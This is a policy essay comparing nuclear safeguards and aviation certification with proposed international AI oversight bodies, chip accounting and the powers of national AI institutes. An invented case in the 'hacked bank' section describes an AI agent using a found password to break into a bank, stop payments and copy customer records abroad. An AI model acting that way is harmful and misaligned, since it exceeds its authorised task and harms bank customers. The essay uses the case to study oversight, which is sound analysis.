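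The accounting authority guards against diversion of nuclear material. A nuclear safety regulator tries to prevent accidents by licensing plants and inspecting their equipment and staff training, and it can order a reactor to shut down. Some countries put both jobs in one organisation. The IAEA has a treaty-based right to check the accounts, but its influence on safety is mainly advisory. It publishes safety standards that countries adopt by choice and sends review teams when a government invites them.

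The best-known of these visits is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. A team of regulators from other countries compares the host's laws, staffing and inspections with the IAEA's standards and writes recommendations. The host decides what to do about them, and a team may return a few years later to see what has changed. The agency runs similar missions for countries planning their first nuclear power plant.

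Peer review is the easiest part of the IAEA system to copy for AI. Staff from the institutes in Singapore and South Korea could spend two weeks in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur reviewing a new institute's plans, without a treaty or access to confidential information. A published report might also help the new institute get funding from its finance ministry.

Another rule worth borrowing comes from the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires governments to separate the nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Brazil passed a law in 2021 to split its regulator from the National Nuclear Energy Commission, which had both regulated nuclear activities and carried them out. Malaysia's AI institute is part of a company that promotes AI, so it would break a comparable rule if it became a regulator.

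### Reduced duties for small states

Most countries have no reactor and very little nuclear material, so full accounting would waste their time. States with little material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine duties. As of June 2025, 86 states had a protocol with the revised wording and 13 still had the original, together about half of all states with nuclear safeguards agreements.

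The original protocol went too far by suspending even the country's first report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks. The board approved a stricter text in 2005, and by 2025 the IAEA had stopped drawing any conclusion about the states that kept the old one. Six states, including Zambia, Mongolia and Saudi Arabia, changed or gave up their old protocols in the year to June 2025. An AI agreement could sensibly excuse a country with no large data centres from most reporting, but it should keep the initial declaration and the right to check it.

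The IAEA also helps countries build their national authorities. Its COMPASS programme works on national accounting systems, and the agency trains junior specialists through safeguards traineeships.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina, both middle-income countries, went further and set up a joint inspectorate. In the 1970s and 1980s they were rivals with enrichment programmes outside full IAEA inspection, and each had reason to wonder what the other was doing. In 1991, with both under civilian rule, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro.

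ABACC has a small permanent staff and borrows specialists from the two national nuclear authorities for most inspections. It sends Brazilians to inspect Argentine plants and Argentines to inspect Brazilian ones. This arrangement keeps costs down and gives each inspector a good reason to be thorough. A four-way agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA lets both agencies verify the same material and coordinate their work, but the IAEA still reaches its own conclusions.

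Neighbouring AI institutes could copy ABACC's cross-inspections. Malaysian testers could examine an Indonesian ministry's chatbot while Indonesians examined a Malaysian one, so neither team would be evaluating its own government's work. But ABACC grew out of a specific worry that a neighbour would build a nuclear bomb. No pair of middle-income countries has a comparable worry about each other's AI, so the two governments would have to keep an AI version going because it saved money and improved their tests.

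### What members pay, and what they get

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Verification gets €171.4 million, more than twice what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute in a year. Nuclear safety and security get €42.8 million. The agency has roughly 2,500 staff in total.

The same document gives a larger total of €759 million, but about a quarter of that, €187.6 million, is for activities for which the agency still had to find donors. Another €129.1 million is for technical cooperation, the programme through which members get equipment, training and expert help in areas such as cancer treatment and food safety.

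Members fund the regular budget on a scale derived from the UN's. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the highest rate at 25%, which the United States pays, and the lowest at 0.001%, which applies to 21 members. The total assessment is about €439 million, so a member at the lowest rate pays roughly €4,400 a year. A flat fee of US$50,000 per country for an African AI institute would be about ten times as much.

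Countries in between pay their UN rate, set in the General Assembly's *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses*, multiplied by about 0.96. South Africa's UN rate of 0.251% becomes 0.241%, or around €1 million a year, and Algeria's 0.087% becomes 0.084%, or a little over €350,000. The agency is phasing out a large discount that poorer members used to get on the nuclear safeguards part of the bill. The last group still receiving it pays 88% of its normal share in 2026, and 32 other members make up the shortfall.

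For a country with no reactor, technical cooperation is the main practical reason to belong to the IAEA. The programme averages about €700,000 per member, although the money isn't divided equally and rich members mostly give more than they receive. An AI agency would need a comparable offer, perhaps computing time and training for testers, to give a country like Zambia a practical reason to join.

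Even this long-established system is short of money. The G77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, complained in February that the draft 2027 budget made no allowance for rising prices. It considered both the regular budget and the technical cooperation allocation too small. In June the agency's head told the board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). More than half of the members had not yet paid. Voluntary contributions fill some gaps, but APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that large contributors such as the United States and China could gain too much say over the agency's priorities. An AI agency would face that risk from the start, because the leading AI developers are also in those two countries.

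### Which of the agency's tools would work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for counterparts to 24 of the agency's verification tools, both for developing models and for the computing hardware behind them. Most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" compare whole institutions instead. Krawec assesses how hard each tool would be to build, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. The paper discusses three tools at length, chosen to show different levels of promise.

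| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, such as news, scientific papers and trade announcements | Public database of model releases, research, company disclosures and hardware shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a country's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers on incidents, outside audits and red-teaming | Medium: depends on companies' willingness |
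| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low: needs an authority that can demand it |

The IAEA's database automatically collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. A small AI institute could spare that much time, and several institutes could each cover a different part of the world, as the agency's analysts do.

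The list is less encouraging than it looks because the ratings, which are one researcher's judgement, are lower for items that need more compulsion. A database of public information can reveal inconsistencies in a company's claims but not what the company has left out. Nuclear inspectors use open sources to cross-check declarations and measurements. Krawec recommends doing the same for AI, but without the inventory, most of the material to cross-check is missing.

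I would rate the hardware inventory higher than Krawec does, at least within one country.

A government can require such a list from data centres on its own soil without an international body, as long as it has a law and an office to receive the reports. Nuclear accounting also starts with a national law and office.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that it has uses throughout the economy. For accounting, the difference that most weakens the comparison is that people can copy a model. Stealing 75 kg of uranium leaves a gap in the stock, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so the records still match the stock.

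The usual reply is to count the hardware, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large, power-hungry buildings. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because it runs through a few companies such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes TSMC's most advanced chipmaking machines.

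Chips are also easier to count than uranium powder. If a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships out 1,000, it should have 24,000. If inspectors find only 23,940, then 60 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the gap. Nuclear inspectors count sealed fuel assemblies the same way, and any gap requires an investigation.

How much the 60 missing chips matter depends on an AI equivalent of the significant quantity, which no treaty defines. South Korea's threshold for its largest-model duties, 10^26 calculations in training, can serve as one. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, about 7,900 chips would reach the threshold in a year. The 60 missing chips would take about 130 years. An inspector could therefore tolerate small losses and concentrate on large clusters, though the number would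 need regular revision as chips and training methods improve.

Counting chips has two serious limits. First, unlike uranium in a sealed store, a chip that has never left its rack may be training a forbidden model, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were. Second, a finished model needs far less hardware to run than it did to train. Eleven large processors can hold Llama 3.1 405B, so a stolen copy of a model that size could run in a room that inspectors would never visit.

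Brundage thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top 100, and harder still the top 1,000. That seems about right. Chip accounting could give warning of a new frontier training run, but it would do little about the misuse of existing models, which is the more immediate problem for a bank in Nairobi.

### Iran and the limits of enforcement

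The IAEA can't punish countries itself. In Iran's case, it supplied evidence and governments decided how to respond. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, inspectors found violations, and the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which led to sanctions. A deal that took effect in 2016 limited Iran's nuclear programme and allowed extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and the deal weakened.

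On June 12, 2025, the agency's board adopted another resolution on Iran's unresolved safeguards issues. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). The United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Fieldwork stopped altogether in February 2026, the month a new war began.

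Iran's last known stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (South Asian Daily, 2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which matches agency head Rafael Grossi's estimate that Iran had enough material for up to ten weapons. Grossi also said there was no evidence that Iran was building one. Inspectors should check such material every month. In June 2026 the agency reported that it could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts, according to the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*. The agency couldn't calculate a balance because it had no closing count to compare with the opening stock.

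The board passed another resolution that month, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (IAEA, 2026). Under INFCIRC/153, the board can call for urgent action and report a country when the agency can't verify its nuclear material, but it can't force anyone to give inspectors access.

Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, concluded that an AI agency might be necessary but would not be sufficient, since the attack came even though hardly anyone had doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time for diplomacy. But a dangerous change to an AI system might take hours or even minutes, Brundage warns, and a board that meets every three months would learn of it far too late.

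Iran had at least accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have accepted much less. Each offers a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, it would place firm duties on Kenya and Malaysia and light ones on the two countries that produce most frontier models. According to Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Middle-income governments would have good reason to ask what the United States and China would open to inspectors before agreeing to count their own chips.

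## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for an international AI body

By late 2026 heads of government, scientists and the leading AI companies were calling for some kind of international AI body. Most of their statements leave open who would carry out inspections. Researchers had already proposed two designs. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would send its own inspectors to AI companies and data centres. A body like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) would check that each country's regulator was inspecting companies properly, without entering the companies itself. The second design would be far more demanding for a country like Kenya or Malaysia, because every member state would need a capable regulator.

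### An agency that inspects companies itself

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a detailed version of the first design, starting with national law. A company planning a very large training run would have to tell its government beforehand, protect the trained model from theft, report on its big data centres and share its safety tests. Each duty could tighten over time. For example, the duty to give notice of a training run might become a duty to assess its risks, and later to ask for permission.

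The paper also describes a way to look for secret training runs. An auditor sends a coded question to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unannounced run. This test shows whether a chip is in use, which a count of chips can't show. It doesn't reveal what work the chip is doing, and that work may be harmless.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes, promote research and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield proposes that it grow out of the existing network of institutes in five phases, starting with joint evaluations and leaving trial inspections of data centres until the fifth. As an incentive to join, a companion treaty would bar countries without a certified national regime from importing the most advanced chips.

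In a country that hosts no leading developer, the institute would mostly keep records of large data centres and their chips. It would also arrange access for inspectors and protect the owners' confidential information. A small team could probably do this, although Malaysia, with its growing data centre industry, would have much more to record than Kenya.

### A body that certifies countries

Robert Trager and colleagues set out the second design in 2023, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The international organisation they proposed would certify jurisdictions and leave companies and individual models to national regulators. Member states would enforce this by refusing to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to that jurisdiction.

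Civil aviation works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national regulators. The audits cover a country's aviation laws, inspector training, airline licensing and follow-up on the faults it finds. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries may turn away planes from a badly supervised country. The US aviation regulator, for example, rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. A middle-income country can meet a demanding standard when the reward is worth the effort. Kenya earned the top US rating in 2017, and Kenya Airways began flying nonstop from Nairobi to New York the next year.

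An AI auditor working on these lines would look for a law that lets officials demand access to a system, staff who can test it, and records of what they found and whether the company fixed it. India, Malaysia and Kenya would all fail today, because India's institute was designed to advise, Malaysia's has no legal powers and Kenya's doesn't exist yet. South Korea would do better, since its law already puts safety duties on companies, but an auditor would ask why the government has suspended the fines.

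| | Agency inspects companies | Body certifies countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | International inspectors | The regulator in the developer's home country |
| What a country with no leading developer must do | Declare large data centres and chips, and admit inspectors | Pass a law, hire inspectors, supervise companies and pass regular audits |
| Penalty | A report to the agency's members, and possibly the loss of chip imports | Loss of the certificate, after which other members restrict trade |
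| Where it is likeliest to fail | A powerful country refuses entry | Members won't shut out a powerful country |

The two designs overlap more than the table shows. Belfield's agency also depends on national regulators, and a certifying body might occasionally want to inspect a data centre directly. The designs differ most when something has gone wrong and the developer's own government is slow to investigate.

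### One hacked bank under each design

In November 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. The case below adapts her example to a middle-income country with an AI institute of 20 people. Its details are invented.

A software firm in the capital rents an AI agent from an American developer to look for flaws in the firm's own programs. The agent finds a password for a client's network, uses it, and starts testing a bank. Card payments stop for nine hours. The agent also copies 40,000 customers' records to a server abroad.

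Under either design, the bank would cut the connection on the first day, an incident response team would help it restore payments, and the institute would save the agent's logs before anyone deleted them. Poorer countries often lack such teams. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

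The logs show what the agent did, but only the developer can say whether the agent had done the same thing to other customers and whether the developer knew that it might.

**With an inspection agency,** the institute sends the logs abroad and asks for help. The agency first checks whether the model is large enough for the treaty to cover. If it is, inspectors visit the developer in California, read its internal reports and test the model with its safeguards removed. They report to the agency's board, which can press the US government to order a fix. The institute has little left to do after the first week. It may receive only a summary of the findings, because the agency has to protect the company's secrets. If the agent runs on a model too small for the treaty to cover, the bank's customers have lost just as much, but the agency has no right to inspect anything.

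With a certifying body, the country's regulator would write directly to its American counterpart. In aviation, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed the plane is entitled to take part. A similar rule for AI could let the bank's country lead and oblige the American regulator to obtain the developer's records. The international body would step in only if the American regulator did nothing. It could then audit that regulator and, as a last resort, withdraw its certificate.

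The auditors would also visit the bank's country to ask why a small firm could run an agent with access to a bank's passwords, and whether the regulator had ever checked. If the answers were poor, the country could lose its own certificate, even though the fault began in California.

Certification gives the victim more control over the investigation, provided the victim has people who can run one. A country with three testers would probably be better off sending the logs to an inspectorate. Neither design provides compensation for the bank, which would have to rely on contracts and the courts.

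In Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, Mottley argues that a buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of sale. A finance ministry could write this right into its next software contract without a treaty, but it would first need to work out which public services would stop if the model were cut off.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

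On September 21, 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made the most prominent request for a new institution. Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long and makes three requests.

It asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". It asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

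The call doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory, which a company can't do to itself. Its phrase "enable verification" would fit either design. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the text doesn't commit the other signatories to inspectors. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call sets no thresholds, creates no agency and binds nobody.

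The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, and the leaders of Kazakhstan and Moldova. By late November HeadTopics put the total at 32 states and the Commission.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch. Of the International Network's ten members, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were represented. India, Brazil and Malaysia were not on the launch list either, although each is writing or considering its own AI rules.

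For Kenya, the second request, a promise of access to trusted evaluation, is more useful than the third, a new institution. The institution could take a decade to set up, while Ruto's government could raise access now with fellow signatories that have testers, such as Canada and Singapore.

### The scientists' register and the companies' watchdog

A letter that about 400 scientists signed in October added a register of security incidents to the list of requests. With such a register, the institute in the hacked bank case could have looked up whether the same agent had broken into anyone else. A register would be much easier to start than an inspectorate, because a handful of governments could agree on a form and begin exchanging reports. Like the registers of AI systems, it would have gaps, but reports from victims, such as banks and hospitals, would help fill them.

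OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including slowing frontier development when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic had issued a similar statement the week before. This support is welcome because inspectors would need the companies' cooperation, but a company gives up little today by asking for a body that might later slow every developer.

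### What Bridgetown produced

On November 23, 2026, Mottley and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

Guterres made his main request in a stronger and a weaker form. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. In the call he read out at the close of the summit, he asked them "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which a government could claim to have done after a single meeting.

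The framework would have six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to carry these out. Gill described it as neither a treaty nor a regulation. He expected countries to make different choices but to use comparable tests and common terms, and to learn from one another's incidents and near misses. The framework is closer to the aviation design than to the IAEA, but it lacks the audits and trade penalties that enforce aviation's rules.

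A second set of requests concerned money and computers. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with about $3 billion in initial commitments. He had asked for the same sum in February and said it was less than 1% of one large technology company's annual revenue, according to Mediafax's *Secretarul general al ONU solicită 3 miliarde*.

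Almost none of this has been pledged. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no firm financial commitments in the hosts' closing declaration and no named donors for the fund. The 27 capacity-building centres are the exception, because they already exist. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reported that they belong to a UN-supported network across five regions.

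| Item | Status after the summit |
|---|---|
| 27 capacity-building centres | Already in a UN-supported network |
| Framework for managing AI risks | Requested, with a deadline of one year in Guterres's speech |
| Independent evaluation of advanced models | Requested as part of the framework |
| Shared regional computing | Proposed, with no sites or owners named |
| Global fund of about $3 billion | Target only, with no donors named |
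| New international institution | Signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call want UN members to explore it |

Even if fully funded, the $3 billion fund would provide only about $23 million per country if divided equally among roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries. That is around three times what Singapore's Digital Trust Centre receives in one year, and the fund is also meant to pay for skills, data and computing power. Regional pools would make the money go further, because ten countries sharing a data centre need only one building and one team of engineers.

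Centres that already have linguists and computer scientists could be useful sooner by writing shared tests in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models do markedly worse in these languages.

States will have several chances in 2027 to turn requests into commitments. The UN holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June, and the G20 meets in Manchester in December. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline Guterres set.

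### Would the great powers join?

"We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the February 2026 summit in Delhi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States still signed the summit's final statement, as did 85 other countries, but the statement contained no concrete commitment to regulate. Before the Bridgetown summit, the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence afterwards that the American or Chinese government had promised anything.

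To ask less of the great powers, Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes a binding agreement on only two dangers: loss of control over the most advanced AI systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover systems that took at least 10^26 to 10^27 calculations to train and showed abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves.

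Stauffacher's model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on stricter standards for the few banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system, and left most other banking rules to each country. A rule based on what a system can do also applies equally to American, Chinese and European models, which might make it easier for rivals to accept. But even under a narrow treaty, the United States and China would have the most to open to inspectors.

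Another reply is to put pressure on companies. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the Bridgetown summit in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary statement on AI security, before they could sell in a market. This would apply the aviation penalty to companies. The EU might be able to make such a threat believable, but Kenya couldn't do it alone, because its banks and ministries would lose the models they use while the developer would lose very little revenue.

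The aviation design would survive an American refusal somewhat better than an inspectorate, which would have few frontier developers to inspect if it couldn't enter California. A certifying body could still audit its own members, help them investigate incidents and agree on common tests, even if its members never dared to block American products. But it would lose any power over the developers, which is a large part of the reason for having such a body.

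### Who pays, and who gets locked out?

Middle-income governments have their own reasons to hesitate. Rules written now might preserve the lead of countries that already have the technology. Stauffacher warns that most nations will reject a binding regime if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Many governments have also had no part in writing the rules so far. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most in the developing world, belonged to none of the major international AI initiatives.

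Defenders of a high threshold can answer that it would take almost nothing away from these countries. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of top-end chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, and no company in Nairobi is planning a run of that size. This answer works for rules about training but not for a ban on chip imports, because a university or a hospital needs the same chips to run and adapt much smaller models. A country with a weak regulator would also lose the hardware it could use to train its own testers. Any such ban should exempt small purchases, much as the IAEA excuses countries with little nuclear material from most routine duties.

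The other complaint is cost. A health ministry that needs nurses would be right to ask why it should help pay for checks on a model from San Francisco. The international body's budget is easier to share fairly, because members can pay according to their income, as they do at the IAEA, or developers can pay a fee. The larger expense for a country is hiring and keeping its own inspectors, and this expense is much larger under the aviation design.

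The proposals usually offer access to AI in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made the same bargain when it promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Stauffacher notes that much of the developing world thinks the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise, and says that access to AI must therefore be "real, funded, and early". The paper suggests helping countries adapt open models to their own languages and laws, pooling computers by region, and funding open models as public goods. Its example of an open model funded as a public good is Switzerland's Apertus, whose makers published the data and training method as well as the model.

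By that standard the Bridgetown proposals fall short, because the fund has no donors and no computers have been provided for the computing pools. A government could protect itself by insisting that its first audit fall due only after the promised testers, training and computing time had arrived. It would still join, pass the necessary law and start reporting incidents at once. Wealthy members would then have a reason to pay early, because an unaudited country would leave them less protected.

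Some critics think the effort is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing hacking laws, with the threat of prison for executives and fines in the billions for their companies. He is right about the timetable, and a prosecution in California would probably change developers' behaviour faster than anything agreed in Bridgetown. But the bank's country in the invented case can't start that prosecution. It can only send its logs to the American authorities and hope they take an interest, so a right to an answer would be worth having.

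## What these bodies may do and what they cannot

Most AI safety institutes have no right to demand answers, even from companies in their own country. They can test any AI system they can buy or download, and they usually publish what they find, but they can't make a company hand over documents, fix a fault or pay a fine.

### Five powers compared

The table covers formal powers and includes the British and EU bodies for comparison. A dash means the government's published plans do not settle the point.

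| Body | Demand information | Test | Publish | Order a change | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, by agreement before release | Yes, except sensitive results | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, except confidential material | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore's institute | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea's institute | No; developers of the largest models report to the science minister | Yes | Yes | No | No; the ministry can, but has suspended fines |
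| India's institute | No | Designs tests with partners | – | No; this is left to sector regulators | No; this is left to sector regulators |
| Malaysia's institute | No | Yes | – | No | No |
| Malaysia's Central AI Authority (proposed) | Yes, through incident reports | Supports testing | – | Yes | – |
| Kenya's institute (draft policy) | No | Yes | – | No | No |
| Kenya's AI Commissioner (Senate bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes, a register | – | Yes |
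| Brazil's committee on AI in the courts | Yes, from courts | Can order audits | Yes, through the judicial council's list | Sets deadlines for courts to fix faults | No |

The EU's office is the only existing body in the table with power over the companies that build models. It can request information from them, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, as Schwab and colleagues explain. Brazil's committee also has real powers, but only over courts.

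The power to demand information probably matters most to a new institute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe two cases that show why. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link government records about the same person. It never got access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered a technical examination of a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives. The examiners found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the system was declared unconstitutional. A fine as small as South Korea's would have achieved far less than the examiners' access did.

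Vietnam gets some of this information through compulsory notifications. By July 2026 it had also designated official categories of high-risk systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). That should leave companies less room to decide for themselves that a product is harmless.

### Twenty jurisdictions, six binding provisions

The most detailed comparison of such rules is a working draft by Schwab and colleagues, dated August 2026. It covers twenty "AI middle powers", their term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The twenty include every jurisdiction in the table above except Malaysia.

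Five researchers searched official laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills between June 8 and July 30. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task) or one of its subclasses, or if it contained duties aimed at the particular risks of such models. That left 101 documents. They treated each relevant section as one "provision" and recorded who had to act, at what stage, how firmly the text was worded and whether the document was legally binding. If a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding.

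A section counted as a provision on evaluation only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something specific. A duty to hold regular audits didn't qualify if the text didn't specify what to examine. An AI model helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

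The search found 136 provisions on evaluation, spread across sixteen jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to evaluate anything:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them.
- South Korea's Framework Act has an article on verifying AI systems that also reaches developers.
- The EU's AI Office must itself check certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale.
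- Brazil's courts must have the impact assessments of their AI audited.

The other two set up evaluation bodies without requiring any evaluations. The draft is inconsistent about South Korea, because its abstract states that no developer outside the EU has a binding duty to evaluate its model. The wording of the Korean article may explain this, since it directs companies to make an effort to have high-impact AI certified in advance but does not oblige them to have it certified.

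Of the 136 provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment, in which a company or agency checks its own system, and 30 allow an independent assessor. Some offer a choice and are counted in both groups. Most of the 136 name a type of test but don't define what result would count as a failure, so a developer could complete the test, find that its model is dangerous and still comply.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, and only the EU's can act on its findings. Of the 144 public bodies the researchers identified, 48% have enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created specifically for AI do. Those four are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's AI Commissioner, a post that has only been proposed in a bill. Ministries, financial supervisors and data protection authorities hold most of the enforcement powers, but few of the people who test AI work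 there.

These figures have several limits. The draft may change, and the twenty jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the proportions don't describe the world as a whole. The count gives a strong article in the EU's Act the same weight as a paragraph of advice. The categories are based partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Rules on AI in general, such as a duty to test any credit-scoring system, could fall outside the search.

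The study counts provisions but doesn't observe practice, which is its largest limit. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that isn't formally law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. South Korea has the opposite problem, because its duties are binding but carry no fines for now. The study is good evidence that most places have no legal link between testing and enforcement, but it can't show how often companies fix a fault because an institute asked them to.

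### Frontier models or systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard believe these institutes are testing the wrong things. They argue that governments designed AI safety institutes to study the dangers of frontier models and gave them no mandate to examine the systems that already help decide who gets welfare, health care or credit. If they are right, giving the institutes more power would not help much. Rich countries have other auditors and regulators to check some of those systems, but in most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia, the new institutes may be the only form of oversight.

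Researchers at Eticas found fewer than twenty published independent audits in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which is strong evidence that deployed systems go unexamined. Eticas sells such audits and would benefit if governments required more of them, but anyone can check the count by looking for audits they missed.

Their audit of a Latin American child-welfare system found a problem that testing a frontier model would not reveal. The system scored 0.94 out of a possible 1 on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk, but at the level that triggered an alert, it identified only 73% of the children who were separated from their families. Only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, so the system could get an excellent ranking score largely by recognising the many children who were never at risk.

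The argument about mandates is weaker, because the mandates of India's and Malaysia's institutes clearly include deployed systems. India's institute has projects on health care bias and algorithm auditing, so it isn't confined to frontier models. Malaysia's digital minister has said that the country's institute will study how to supervise the use of AI models by organisations in different sectors, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026).

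Neither country's institute has published an audit of a deployed system, and neither could compel a ministry or a bank to allow one. They lack access and staff, which a broader mandate would not provide.

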